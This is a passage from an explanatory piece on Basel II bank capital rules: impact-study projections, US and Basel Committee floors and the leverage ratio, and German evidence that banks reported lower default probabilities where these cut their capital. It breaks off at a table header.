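A bank that cared only about accuracy could also have disliked the US limits. A floor stops a bank's capital requirement from falling even when its risks have fallen, and a leverage ratio ignores risk. In their joint letter, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual argued that the leverage ratio would either make the safest banks hold more capital than their risks justified or push them into riskier assets to earn a return on that capital. Washington Mutual (2007) objected separately that a seriously flawed trial calculation had led regulators to depart from the international agreement. Wachovia asked for an advanced approach calibrated no more harshly than the international one.

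The four banks also accepted that their requirements should sometimes rise. By their own analysis, the international version of Basel II would require 23% more capital in a recession than in good times, which would put the recession requirement 12.5% above Basel I's. These figures imply a requirement about 8.5% below Basel I's in good times. If the banks believed their analysis, they were asking for requirements that moved with risk rather than ones that were always low. However, the economy was strong when they wrote, so their requirements would have fallen before they rose.

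Cost explains the banks' request for the standardised approach better than a wish for accuracy does. The standardised approach kept Basel I's single risk weight for most unrated companies, while the advanced approach would have separated sound companies from weak ones even with a floor on total required capital. The banks had already paid for systems that measured risk for their own purposes. Their request suggests they did not think it worth paying again for the regulators' version if it freed little capital.

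The request is still limited evidence. The banks asked for a choice and did not say which method they would use. Their letter of February 2007 repeated their support for the advanced approach, and they would have preferred it on international terms. The US draft also differed from the international text in other ways, such as how it defined default and treated loans to smaller companies. The banks blamed these differences for part of their costs, so the method may have become more expensive for them as it became less rewarding.

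Many bankers probably found the two aims hard to tell apart. Kathleen Marinangel ran a savings bank in McHenry, Illinois, whose $275 million of assets made it far too small for internal ratings. She told the same hearing that she had been frustrated for years by rules that gave a mortgage for 90% of a home's value the same weight as one for 20%. When she tested a more detailed set of categories on her own bank, its capital requirement fell. She was comfortable with this because she thought the old requirement was wrong and wanted to lend more to small businesses.

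If a bank had campaigned for internal ratings even though they would raise its own capital requirement, that would be much better evidence that it wanted accuracy. None of the banks in these letters and hearings did so. The four large banks objected to US provisions that they said made capital requirements higher than abroad, and they didn't object to any provision for making requirements too low. Their silence on this proves little, though, because few companies complain to their regulator that a rule is too lenient.

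The case that lower capital was the decisive motive is strongest for the largest US banks in 2006, which asked for the option not to use the advanced approach after regulators moved to limit how much capital it would save them. The case is weaker for the IIF's campaign before 2001. Its members could have worked out that safe loans would need less capital under their own models, but regulators had not yet offered them much of a reward.

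## How large a capital reduction did the impact studies project?

The trial calculation that led US regulators to propose their limits was the fourth quantitative impact study (QIS 4). In it, 26 US institutions calculated that Basel II would require them to hold 15.5% less capital in total than Basel I did. QIS 5, which covered 31 other countries, projected a 7.1% reduction for large banks using the advanced IRB approach. The two percentages come from different rules and different groups of banks, and neither measures how much capital a bank would save by choosing internal ratings over the standardised approach.

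### What a bank does in an impact study

In an impact study, a bank applies a proposed rule to the loans it already has. For QIS 3, the Basel Committee gave banks an electronic workbook, instructions and a detailed draft of the rules. Each bank entered its loans and its own estimates of their risk, and the workbook calculated a capital requirement from them. Regulators then compared the result with the bank's requirement under Basel I.

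Suppose a bank has €10 billion of corporate loans and €5 billion of mortgages. Basel I requires €800 million of capital for the corporate loans and €200 million for the mortgages. If the new formulas require €650 million and €80 million respectively, and the new charge for operational risk adds €70 million, the total falls by 20%, from €1 billion to €800 million.

A bank's impact-study estimate applies only to the loans it held at the time and the draft rules it was given. The estimate also covers the minimum capital requirement rather than the capital the bank actually holds, a distinction Williams (2005) stressed to Congress as acting head of the OCC in *Statement of Julie L. Williams*.

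### QIS 3 and the first US figure

The Basel Committee ran a limited impact study in 2000 and a second in 2001. Its *Results of the Second Quantitative Impact Study* (2001) describes the second as a test of the January 2001 draft. The third study, QIS 3, began in October 2002 and was the first to test a complete set of proposals. More than 350 banks in 43 countries took part.

According to the Basel Committee's *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003), large banks in the G10 countries would have needed 11% more capital than under Basel I if they used the standardised approach, 3% more under foundation IRB and 2% less under advanced IRB. Smaller G10 banks would have needed 3% more under the standardised approach and 19% less under foundation IRB. The Basel Committee (2003) considered the results broadly consistent with its objectives and thought they overstated the eventual requirements,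 partly because banks could not yet identify all the unused credit lines they were free to cancel, which would need no capital.

The total capital requirement for the 22 US bank holding companies in the study fell by 6% under the advanced approach. The presentation *Basel's Third Quantitative Impact Study* (2003) breaks this into a 17% fall from credit risk and an 11% increase from the new charge for operational risk. According to the presentation, no supervisor had reviewed the data, and the results for individual banks could be very inaccurate. John Hawke, then Comptroller of the Currency, told Institutional Investor, in *Basel under threat*, that the results were "not reliable" because banks lacked data and had misunderstood some of the rules. He asked for another study.

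### QIS 4: 26 US institutions

The US agencies began that study in October 2004, using the Basel II text agreed in June. The FDIC calculated that the 26 participants held more than 57% of US banking assets. These banks reported only on the advanced approaches, the only ones US regulators then planned to adopt.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS, then the regulator of savings institutions) published the full results in *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006). Participants made their own estimates of risk as best they could with the data they had. The agencies did not require these estimates to meet Basel II's standards, and supervisors did not check the figures. The US study also left out the scaling factor of 1.06.

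The agencies measured the change in two ways:

- Minimum required capital is the total of capital and provisions that an institution needs. Under Basel II it covers expected losses, unexpected losses and certain deductions. It fell by 12.5%.
- Effective minimum required capital is what remains after subtracting the provisions that count towards the total. It fell by 15.5%.

The second percentage is larger mainly because it starts from a smaller base. For example, a bank might need $100 million of capital and provisions under Basel I and $87.5 million under Basel II, a fall of 12.5%. If $20 million of provisions count in both cases, the bank needs $80 million from other sources under Basel I and $67.5 million under Basel II, a fall of 15.6%. The second measure is closer to what shareholders and other investors would have to provide.

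Both percentages are for the 26 institutions added together, so the largest ones count most. The median institution saw its effective requirement fall by 26%, because a few of the biggest had smaller reductions. For core capital, which regulators call Tier 1, the total requirement fell by 22% and the median by 31%. The results for single institutions ranged from a fall of 47% to a rise of 56%. (A figure of 17% for the total also circulated. It was the agencies' preliminary estimate of May 2005, which they later revised to 15.5%.)

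Including the 1.06 factor would have made the reduction smaller but would not have removed it. Credit exposures accounted for about 84% of the new requirement, so raising that portion by 6% would still have left a fall of at least about 8%, compared with 12.5% without the factor.

Powell (2005), *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, also gave the Senate Banking Committee figures for the 26 institutions. Powell, then chair of the FDIC, considered a case in which their insured banks held just enough Tier 1 capital to count as well capitalised on Basel II's measure of risk. At 17 of the institutions, that capital would be less than 4% of total assets, a level US leverage rules treated as undercapitalised. Under the existing risk weights, only three institutions would fall below 4%.

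### Mortgages down, credit cards up

The changes for some kinds of lending were much larger than the total change. The table uses the first measure because the agencies could not divide provisions among portfolios.

| Portfolio in QIS 4 | Share of Basel I requirement | Change in requirement | Effect on total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies, banks and governments | 33.9% | −21.9% | −7.4 |
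| Home mortgages | 11.1% | −61.4% | −6.8 |
| Home equity lines | 6.1% | −74.3% | −4.6 |
| Income-producing property | 4.0% | −41.4% | −1.7 |
| Small business loans | 4.6% | −26.6% | −1.2 |
| Credit cards | 6.1% | +66.0% | +4.0 |
| Operational risk | none | new charge | +9.2 |
| Total, including smaller items | 100% | −12.5% | −12.5 |

Without the new charge for operational risk, the total would have fallen by nearly 22%. Mortgages and home equity lines (credit lines secured on the borrower's home) made up 17% of the Basel I requirement but produced a large part of the reduction. Every institution in the study needed less capital for its mortgages, with reductions of 18% to 99%.

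The credit card result shows that the formulas did not favour every kind of lending. The institutions' average estimates for card balances were a PD of 4.5% and an LGD of 92%. The expected loss alone was therefore about $4 per $100 owed, half of what Basel I required for all card losses. The first measure counts expected losses in full.

In *Basel II: Capital Changes in the U.S. Banking System* (2005), Thomas Curry, a director of the FDIC, told a House hearing that insured institutions' holdings of home equity lines had tripled in five years. He said the agencies believed that lenders had also loosened their standards considerably. Yet the loans had performed well so far, and that record drove the reduction in capital. A bank could report its losses on these loans accurately and still have little idea how the newer ones would perform in a recession.

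### QIS 5: the international figures

Banks outside the United States took part in QIS 5 between October and December 2005. The workbooks reflected the latest rule changes, including the 1.06 factor, and the Basel Committee's *QIS 5* (2005) records that banks also answered a questionnaire on their data quality. The final report used data from 382 banks in 32 countries, including US figures from QIS 4 where possible.

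The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006), published that June, divided banks into two groups. A large, or Group 1, bank had more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, was diversified and operated internationally. All other banks were in Group 2. For the G10 countries, the changes from Basel I were:

| Banks | Standardised | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
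|---|---|---|---|
| Large (Group 1) | +1.7% (30 banks) | −1.3% (43 banks) | −7.1% (62 banks) |
| Smaller (Group 2) | −1.3% (130 banks) | −12.3% (108 banks) | −26.7% (12 banks) |

If each large bank used the approach it was most likely to adopt, the average reduction would be 6.8%, or 10.6% for Tier 1 capital alone. None of the large G10 banks intended to use the standardised approach.

The 26.7% figure in the table comes from 12 of the 146 banks in the smaller-bank group. Smaller banks did more retail lending, especially mortgages, where the IRB formulas cut requirements most. The figure is easy to mistake for a large-bank result because QIS 4, which covered large US institutions, found a median reduction of 26%.

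The US and international results are also hard to compare. A trade-press article, *QIS5 results show US right to worry*, compared the 12.5% fall in QIS 4 with the 7.1% fall for large banks in QIS 5. But QIS 5 subtracted provisions, so the most comparable US figure is a 15.5% fall. The 7.1% also includes US institutions. Without them, large G10 banks would have needed 4.5% less capital under the IRB approach they were most likely to adopt. The gap between the United States and the rest of the G10 was therefore wider than the article's two figures imply, though part of it exists because the US study left out the 1.06 factor.

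### What a bank gained by changing its method

All of these percentages compare Basel II with Basel I. But Basel II was going to replace Basel I, so a bank deciding whether to seek approval for internal ratings had to compare the IRB approach with the standardised one. The difference between the standardised and foundation IRB columns of the QIS 5 table seems to give the saving from moving to foundation IRB, which would be only about 3% for large banks.

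Subtracting one column's average from the other's does not show how much capital banks would save, because different banks supplied the figures in each column. Suppose a safe bank and a risky bank each need €100 million under Basel I. The safe bank would need €100 million under the standardised approach and €80 million under foundation IRB. The risky bank would need €110 million under foundation IRB and does not report a standardised figure. The standardised average is then €100 million and the foundation average €95 million, which suggests a saving of 5%, although the only bank that reported both figures would save 20%.

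The Basel Committee therefore made a separate comparison using only banks that had supplied figures for both methods:

| G10 banks | Foundation IRB compared with standardised | Advanced IRB compared with foundation IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Large (Group 1) | −13.3% | −5.1% |
| Smaller (Group 2) | −8.1% | −6.6% |

This is the best available measure of banks' incentive to adopt internal ratings. On these averages, a large bank that needed €10 billion of capital under the standardised approach would need €8.67 billion under foundation IRB and about €8.23 billion under advanced IRB. If capital again costs six percentage points more than borrowing, the full saving of €1.77 billion would be worth about €106 million a year. The two columns cover partly different banks, so the combined saving is approximate.

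For large banks, the first step, from the standardised approach to foundation IRB, reduced required capital by several times the 2% to 3% that the Committee had planned in January 2001. The reduction was also about twice as large as in QIS 3, where the banks that completed the foundation approach needed 10% more capital than under Basel I if they used the standardised approach and 3% more under foundation IRB, a saving of about 6%. The rules, the participants and the economy had all changed since QIS 3, so it is unclear how much of the increase in savings the Committee intended.

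Foundation IRB required less capital than the standardised approach for 65% of the G10 banks that could make the comparison, and advanced IRB required less than foundation IRB for 79%, so not every bank would have gained.

The measure has weaknesses. Only 39 of the 82 large G10 banks supplied figures for more than one approach, partly because some supervisors did not ask for them. Banks also took less care over the approach they did not plan to use. For example, if a bank planning to use foundation IRB did not look up all its borrowers' credit ratings, it would have applied a 100% risk weight to some sound companies and overstated its capital requirement under the standardised approach. The comparison also ignores the temporary floors that would limit reductions in the first years. It dates from a period of few defaults, when IRB requirements were low. In a recession, IRB requirements would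 rise faster than standardised ones, and the reduction would shrink.

### The same loans, very different capital

Differences between banks' results could simply reflect differences between their loans. To test this, the US agencies asked some QIS 4 participants how they had rated the same borrowers. The agencies used shared national credits, which are large loans that one bank arranges and then sells in part to others. Because the banks hold parts of the same loan to the same company, their estimates of its risk should be close.

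Powell's testimony compared different banks' capital requirements for the same set of loans, using one bank as the benchmark. The other banks' requirements ranged from 30% below the benchmark to 190% above it. If the benchmark bank needed $8 million of capital, the lowest would have needed $5.6 million and the highest $23.2 million.

The agencies ran a similar check on mortgages, describing specific types of loan and asking several institutions for their estimates. One example was an adjustable-rate mortgage at least three years old, for 80% of the home's value, to a borrower with a credit score of 720. Powell reported risk weights from 5% to 80% for mortgages with identical characteristics. On a $100,000 loan, that range means between $400 and $6,400 of capital, compared with $4,000 under Basel I.

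Some of the variation arose because institutions used different years of data, mixed internal with external records, and discounted recoveries at different rates. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS concluded that such differences in data and method explained more of the variation than differences in the loans did.

The agencies also found that certain institutions tended to produce lower requirements than others across the shared loans. Random errors about individual companies would tend to cancel out, so a consistent gap points to something in the institution's method. The cause could be a deliberate lean towards low estimates, a database that happened to cover only good years, or a more accurate method than the other banks had. The banks could not all be right, but the comparison did not include later defaults, so it cannot show which were wrong.

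### Why the requirements came out low

The economy was one reason, since few borrowers were defaulting in 2004 and banks' ratings partly reflected that. A company that a bank rated 5 on its internal scale in good times might slip to a 7 in a downturn, with a higher PD. The agencies estimated that capital requirements for some portfolios could rise or fall by 20% or more over an economic cycle like the recent US ones. QIS 3 had taken place in the weaker economy of 2002, which helps explain why its US reduction was smaller. But the rules had also changed between the two studies, some institutions had found ways to calculate operational risk that gave lower capital requirements, and the institutions that were new to QIS 4 had a history of lower loan losses.

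Gaps in the data probably lowered the results further. Basel II required an LGD that reflected a downturn, but only a handful of institutions had made that adjustment, and only for some portfolios. Even fewer had included the cost of recovering bad loans, such as staff and lawyers. Many had less than the required five to seven years of data, and longer records often didn't cover a full range of economic conditions. In QIS 5, too, few G10 or European banks had fully allowed for a downturn in their LGDs, and the Basel Committee thought many had underestimated its effect.

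Other gaps raised the estimates of required capital. Most US institutions could not yet identify all the loans that qualified for lower capital because of collateral or guarantees, so they reported the rest as unprotected. A few that lacked the data for an estimate used a deliberately cautious one. The agencies could not measure these effects, and in February 2006 they called their analysis inconclusive on whether QIS 4 had overstated or understated the capital a finished Basel II would require.

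The FDIC had already taken a firmer view, expecting requirements to fall further once Basel II was in operation. In an appendix to Powell's testimony, it compared the institutions' expected losses with the loans they had actually written off, after subtracting recoveries. The institutions expected to lose $43.7 billion over the following year, more than twice the $21.5 billion they had written off in 2004. The expected loss was 1.28% of lending, while actual write-offs had averaged 0.55% over the previous ten years and 0.93% over the previous twenty, a period that included the banking crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. On this evidence, the institutions as a group had been cautious in their estimates.

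The comparison is inexact because an expected loss under Basel II should include recovery costs and an allowance for a downturn, which would make it somewhat higher than average write-offs. The FDIC acknowledged this but thought the gap was too large to be explained this way. The group average could also hide estimates that were too low at individual institutions or for newer products such as home equity lines. Still, the comparison is the most direct check on the banks' estimates in either study, and it gives no sign that the banks were generally optimistic.

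### A lower requirement is not proof of optimism

If the banks were cautious, the reduction must have come mostly from the formulas. Curry cited an FDIC paper from December 2003, before QIS 4 began, that supports this. It estimated PDs and LGDs from twenty years of US banks' write-offs, put them into the Basel II formulas, and also found a substantial reduction in capital. Banks' optimism could not have caused that reduction, because the paper didn't use estimates supplied by banks.

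If a bank's corporate loans have a true PD of 0.5% and the bank reports it accurately, it would need about 30% less capital for them than under Basel I. If the true PD were 1% and the bank reported 0.5%, the impact study would show the same reduction. The projected fall therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that banks underestimated their risks. Detecting underestimation requires comparing the banks' estimates with something else, such as later defaults.

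The studies are also a poor guide to how banks would behave once a lower PD reduced the capital they had to hold, so cautious estimates in 2004 are weak evidence that banks would stay cautious. A bank's workbook entries did not affect its capital requirement, so it had no immediate reason to understate its risks. It may even have had a reason to overstate them, because the Basel Committee had based the 1.06 factor on the results of QIS 3, and a bank could expect regulators to tighten the rules if a study showed requirements falling too far.

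## How did regulators respond to the projected reductions?

After QIS 4, US regulators tightened their plans by delaying the US version of Basel II and limiting how far a bank's capital requirement could fall in the first years. The Basel Committee saw a smaller reduction in QIS 5 and changed nothing. Neither altered the risk formulas that had produced most of the reduction, so the limits outside the formulas largely determined how much a bank could gain from a low estimate of risk.

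### The American delay

The US agencies had planned to publish a proposed rule in mid-2005, but on 29 April, after a first look at the QIS 4 results, they announced a delay. Williams (2005) told Congress two weeks later that a delay was "the only responsible course of action". The agencies did not yet know whether the results reflected real differences in risk, shortcomings in the study and in banks' preparations, or a fault in Basel II itself. She acknowledged that banks were already investing in new systems, needed details of the rules, and worried that large foreign competitors would move first.

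At the same hearing, Thomas Curry of the FDIC said that more than a third of the reductions for individual loan types at individual banks were between 50% and almost 100%, according to the trade-press report *QIS 4 results are worrisome, say banking agencies*. He also pointed out that the previous ten years had been some of the best in banking, and doubted that capital requirements based on data from such a period could withstand extreme losses.

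On 30 September 2005 the agencies announced that they would go ahead, but more slowly. Banks would begin calculating their requirements under both sets of rules in January 2008, a year later than planned, with the old rules still in force. For at least three years after that, transitional floors would apply. A bank's requirement could not fall below 95% of the old one in the first period, 90% in the second and 85% in the third, and it would need its regulator's approval to move to the next period. The Basel Committee's April 2003 draft had allowed larger falls, of 10% in the first year and 20% in the second.

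### The FDIC and the leverage ratio

The agencies also kept the leverage ratio, the US minimum for capital as a share of total assets. A 1991 law had made it part of Prompt Corrective Action, which requires regulators to step in as an insured bank's capital falls below successive set levels. A bank needed core (Tier 1) capital of 4% of its assets to count as adequately capitalised and 5% to count as well capitalised, however safe its loans were.

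Basel II was heading for a conflict with the leverage ratio. *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Thompson, 2006), a memo from the FDIC's acting head of supervision to its board, reported that Basel II would have required Tier 1 capital of less than 4% of total assets at 24 of the 26 QIS 4 institutions, and less than 2% at ten of those. If Basel II went ahead unchanged, Thompson wrote, regulators would have to either weaken the leverage ratio or make banks build an expensive system whose results they could not use.

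Powell thought banks should have to meet the leverage ratio even when it required more capital than Basel II. Basel II required no capital for some material risks, such as a rise in interest rates that makes a bank's existing loans less valuable. It also relied on banks' subjective estimates, and he told the Senate that no model could predict "the 100 year flood" with any confidence. He supported going ahead with Basel II only if the leverage ratio stayed, but he wanted the ratio to be a backstop. He argued that regulators should eventually adjust Basel II so that it required more capital than the leverage ratio for most banks in most circumstances.

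The FDIC's staff also doubted the formulas. Thompson explained that regulators had chosen the correlations, which determine how much capital a given PD requires, knowing what the resulting requirements would be. They based their choices partly on research into actual defaults, and partly on banks' own estimates of the capital they needed and long negotiations between countries. The 99.9% confidence level was therefore less exact than it looked. Even with perfect PDs and LGDs, the staff saw no strong reason to treat the result as an objective measure of how much capital a bank should have.

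### A trigger at 10%

The 2006 proposed rule added a test for the whole banking system. If total minimum capital fell by 10% or more from its level under the old rules, ignoring the effect of the floors, the agencies would treat the fall as a reason to change the formulas or other parts of the framework. QIS 4's projected reductions of 12.5% and 15.5% would both have exceeded this threshold. However, the agencies decided not to change the formulas until banks had systems that met Basel II's standards.

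The trigger would have protected the system's total capital, but it gave an individual bank little reason to be careful with its estimates. Suppose the rule covered 26 banks of equal size, and one of them cut its requirement by a quarter by choosing a lower probability of default. The total would fall by less than 1%, and the bank would keep its saving. If 25 of the banks did this, the total would fall by about 24% and regulators would tighten the formula for all 26. The one bank that had reported its risks honestly would then need more capital because of what the others had done.

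In July 2007 the four agencies announced that they would drop the 10% benchmark from the final rule but keep the transitional floors. They also promised a study of the new approach before any bank left the last floor period. According to the OCC, the final rule still required the largest banks to use the most advanced methods. The agencies planned to offer a standardised option only to other banks, so the four large banks that had asked for it in 2006 did not get it.

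### Why the Basel Committee kept 1.06

The Basel Committee could have raised requirements simply by increasing its scaling factor of 1.06. The factor came from a change in how the Committee treated expected losses. The April 2003 draft required capital against both expected and unexpected losses. In October 2003, in what became known as the Madrid compromise, the Committee dropped the requirement for expected losses and instead compared them with each bank's provisions. Thompson described the 1.06 as roughly the extra capital needed to keep that change neutral, measured against the results of QIS 3. The factor did not represent any particular risk, and the Committee chose it to keep total capital about where it had been.

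In May 2006 the Basel Committee reviewed the factor in light of QIS 4 and QIS 5 and kept it unchanged. It concluded that the strong economy had lowered the results but could not say by how much, and it still had doubts about the data. Its chairman, Jaime Caruana, said he expected supervisors to make sure banks kept a solid capital base throughout the economic cycle.

QIS 5 projected that required capital would fall 6.8% at large G10 banks, even with the factor of 1.06 included. To bring their total back to the Basel I level, the Committee would have had to raise the factor to at least about 1.14, and somewhat higher in practice because the factor did not apply to the charges for operational and market risk.

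A higher factor would also have made internal ratings less attractive to adopt, because it would have raised every IRB requirement. But banks already using internal ratings would have saved slightly more capital by lowering their risk estimates. On €1 billion of corporate loans, lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% saves €18.2 million of capital without the factor and €19.3 million with it.

American and international regulators both thought the evidence too uncertain to justify changing the formulas, and both set temporary floors on capital requirements. They differed mainly in how far they would let requirements fall while they waited for better evidence, and in the leverage ratio, which the United States would keep after the temporary floors ended.

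### What a floor does to the value of a low estimate

Suppose a US bank's only assets are $1 billion of ordinary unsecured loans to unrated companies, with a true probability of default (PD) of 1%. The old rules require $80 million of capital. Leaving aside operational risk and the 1.06 scaling factor, the IRB formula requires $73.9 million if the bank reports a PD of 1% and $55.7 million if it reports 0.5%.

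The table shows the capital the bank would need under the US transitional floors and under the 72.5% output floor that the Basel Committee adopted later. The output floor works in the same way but is permanent, and the IRB result is compared with the standardised approach, which also requires $80 million for these loans.

| Limit | Requirement at a PD of 1% ($ million) | Requirement at a PD of 0.5% ($ million) | Gain from the lower estimate ($ million) |
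|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 55.7 | 18.2 |
| 95% floor ($76 million) | 76.0 | 76.0 | 0 |
| 90% floor ($72 million) | 73.9 | 72.0 | 1.9 |
| 85% floor ($68 million) | 73.9 | 68.0 | 5.9 |
| 72.5% output floor ($58 million) | 73.9 | 58.0 | 15.9 |

In the first period the floor is above both IRB results, so it sets the requirement whichever PD the bank reports. Regulators call such a floor binding. The bank gains nothing by reporting a lower PD, but it still saves $4 million compared with the old rules.

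The 90% floor is more useful. A bank that reports the true PD keeps its whole saving of $6.1 million, so it still has the full incentive to adopt internal ratings. If it reports half the true PD, it gains only another $1.9 million. A floor set just below the honest result can therefore reward a bank for building a good rating system while removing most of the reward for understating risk. But to set such a floor, regulators would need to know roughly what the honest result was, and they relied on the bank for that information.

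The 72.5% output floor is too low to have much effect in this case. The bank can halve its PD and still keep 87% of the gain. Only a further cut would gain the bank nothing, because a PD of 0.25% would lower the IRB result to $39.6 million while the requirement stayed at $58 million.

For a bank whose borrowers really do have a PD of 0.5%, the same floor already binds at the honest estimate, and the bank needs $2.3 million more capital than that estimate implies. Lowering the estimate to 0.25% would save nothing, whereas without a floor it would save $16.1 million. An output floor therefore discourages low estimates most at banks whose requirements are already lowest relative to the standardised approach, whether those banks have the most optimistic models or the safest loans.

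Another weakness of transitional floors is that a bank that expects the floor to disappear in three years still has a reason to build a model that produces low PDs, because it will eventually collect the full $18.2 million. It may want to start early, since supervisors could be suspicious of estimates that fell as soon as the floor ended.

The leverage ratio has a similar effect on Tier 1 capital. To count as well capitalised, the bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and 5% of its total assets. Lowering the PD from 1% to 0.5% reduces the first requirement from $55.4 million to $41.8 million, but the second stays at $50 million, so the bank saves $5.4 million of Tier 1 capital instead of $13.6 million. It can still save on weaker forms of capital, such as long-term debt, which don't count towards the leverage ratio. The bank needs total capital of at least 10%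 of its risk-weighted assets, and the lower PD would let it hold $17.3 million less of these weaker forms.

Unlike the floors, the leverage ratio doesn't depend on risk weights, so no one can lower the requirement by arguing that a type of loan is safe. For the same reason, it is most likely to bind for a bank with very safe assets. Such a bank could move into riskier loans without needing more Tier 1 capital.

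### The floors become permanent

The final US rule took effect in April 2008, but the financial crisis that had begun in 2007 led regulators to delay or waive some of its compliance dates. In 2010 Congress went further than the agencies had by passing the Collins Amendment, a section of the Dodd-Frank Act quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Implementation of the Basel Capital Regulatory Framework*. The amendment made the "generally applicable" capital requirement, the one that applies to ordinary banks, a floor under any other capital requirement that regulators set. It also barred them from lowering the minimum below what applied to insured banks in July 2010.

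This is in effect a floor of 100% with no end date. The bank in the example would need $80 million whether it reported a PD of 1% or 0.5%. Internal ratings could still raise its requirement but could no longer bring it below the general requirement, so large US banks no longer had the adoption incentive that the Basel Committee had worked to create.

Some banks still had an incentive to report a lower probability of default (PD). The advanced approaches include a charge for operational risk that the general US rules lack. If that charge added $10 million, the bank's advanced requirement would be $83.9 million, and reporting a lower PD could reduce it by $3.9 million before it reached the floor. A credit card lender could get a much larger reduction, because its advanced requirement might be far above the general one.

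A floor this high also weakens the link between risk and capital. If we again leave operational risk aside, a bank whose borrowers have a PD of 0.5% could let that PD rise to almost 1.3% before its capital requirement went up.

The Basel Committee did not agree on a permanent floor of its own until December 2017. The floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give, so internal models can still reduce that total by up to 27.5%. Because it applies to the bank as a whole, a low result for mortgages does not trigger it if other results are high enough. The Committee dropped the 1.06 factor at the same time. In QIS 5, large G10 banks' average reduction from using advanced IRB instead of the standardised approach was less than 27.5%, so the floor would not have affected a bank with the average reduction, though the standardised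 rules have since changed.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Large US banks still calculate two capital requirements and must meet the stricter one. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC proposed to end this. According to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), the largest and most internationally active banks would use a single new framework, and the advanced approaches would disappear. Regulators would set the risk weights for credit risk, using details such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. In a memo to their board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Federal Reserve staff Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) wrote that the advanced approaches had "added complexity and burden without commensurate benefits" and that the new framework would be simpler and give more consistent results.

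The proposal was not final at the start of December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The March text gave banks no deadline for putting the rules into effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

US regulators are still pursuing lower capital requirements. Aiken and colleagues estimated that the March proposals, together with planned changes to stress tests, would reduce the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the strongest form of capital, by 4.8%. The reduction would come from the stress test changes and a smaller surcharge on the most systemically important banks. The new framework alone would instead raise requirements by 1.4%, because higher charges for trading would outweigh lower charges for lending.

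Smaller banks could choose the new framework, and the staff expected some to find it attractive because it requires less capital for certain safer loans. This adoption incentive is much like the one in Basel II, but there is far less room for a reporting incentive because a bank would no longer supply its own estimates of default probability. Some room may remain because the risk weight on a corporate loan would depend on the borrower's "assessed creditworthiness". The Dodd-Frank Act also made regulators remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so at least part of that assessment may fall to the bank.

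The European Union and the United Kingdom have kept internal ratings for credit risk but chosen to limit how much capital banks can save by using them. EU law introduced the output floor at 50% in January 2025 and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The UK scheduled its version to begin in January 2027. At 50%, the floor for the bank in the example would be $40 million, so the bank would keep the whole $18.2 million gain from halving the PD.

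Market risk is an exception to the US retreat from models. Aiken and colleagues wanted to make it easier for banks to use robust models of their trading losses, and to give banks more credit for diversification. *Basel III*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, notes that the US proposal would not apply the 72.5% floor to these modelled risks. A US bank could therefore still use its own estimates to lower its capital requirement for trading, though no longer for lending.

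## Did banks using internal ratings underestimate their risks?

More of a bank's borrowers may default than it predicted because its PDs were too low or because the year was unusually bad. A better test is to compare ratings of the same company, in the same year, from banks that gain from a low estimate and banks that do not. Behn and colleagues (Journal of Finance, 2022) used thousands of such cases created by Germany's introduction of Basel II. Banks reported PDs 22% to 29% lower where the estimate determined their capital requirement, and defaults showed that the lower PDs were the inaccurate ones.

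### One company, two banks

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 applied to use internal ratings. Each gave its supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, usually by business unit, and had up to five years to move them to internal ratings. For each portfolio, the supervisor had to approve a model that the bank had already used internally for at least three years. Supervisors could examine only a limited number of models at a time, so from 2008 to 2012 many of these banks had some corporate loans on internal ratings and others still on the standardised approach.

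To win approval to use internal ratings for their remaining loans, the banks also had to report PDs for those loans. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of the 45 banks. Bank A has already moved its loans to manufacturers onto internal ratings, so a lower PD for the toolmaker reduces its capital requirement. Bank B is still waiting for approval to do this, so its PD for the toolmaker doesn't affect its current requirement.

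Two banks lending to the same company should estimate about the same probability of default, even if one has better collateral. German loan contracts commonly contain a cross-default clause, so a company that defaults on one loan is in default on all of them. Better collateral would lower a bank's loss given default, but not the probability of default.

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. They compared PDs for the same company in the same year, and also allowed for some banks being more optimistic than others about all their borrowers. The gap ranged from 22% to 29% across these comparisons. For a company with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the PD to about 0.5%. The bank would then need between €5.85 and €6.09 of capital per €100 lent, instead of €5.19, an increase of roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

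This comparison shows that the banks disagreed, but not who was right. For that, the study compared PDs with defaults over the following year:

| Loans from the 45 banks | Average PD | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach, 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| Internal ratings, 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| Standardised approach, 2008–2012 | 2.62% | 2.17% |
| Internal ratings, 2008–2012 | 1.76% | 2.59% |

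For loans on internal ratings, where the estimated probability of default (PD) affected capital, PDs were too low in all five years. PDs that did not affect capital were about right in 2008 and somewhat too high afterwards. The loans on internal ratings defaulted more often than the others despite having lower PDs.

Better collateral did not make up for this. Banks' initial write-offs were similar on both sets of loans, at about 0.5%. After later corrections, banks had lost between 0.64 and 0.78 percentage points more on the portfolios with internal ratings.

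The approved models were slightly better than the models still awaiting approval at predicting which companies would default. But a model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still give all of them probabilities of default that are too low, and the capital formula depends on the probabilities themselves, not the ranking.

### How much capital was missing?

Behn and colleagues also estimated how much more capital the banks would have needed if their PDs had matched actual defaults. They sorted the loans on internal ratings into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated each group's requirement from its actual default rate.

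| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the PD | Capital per €100 at the reported PD | Capital per €100 at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
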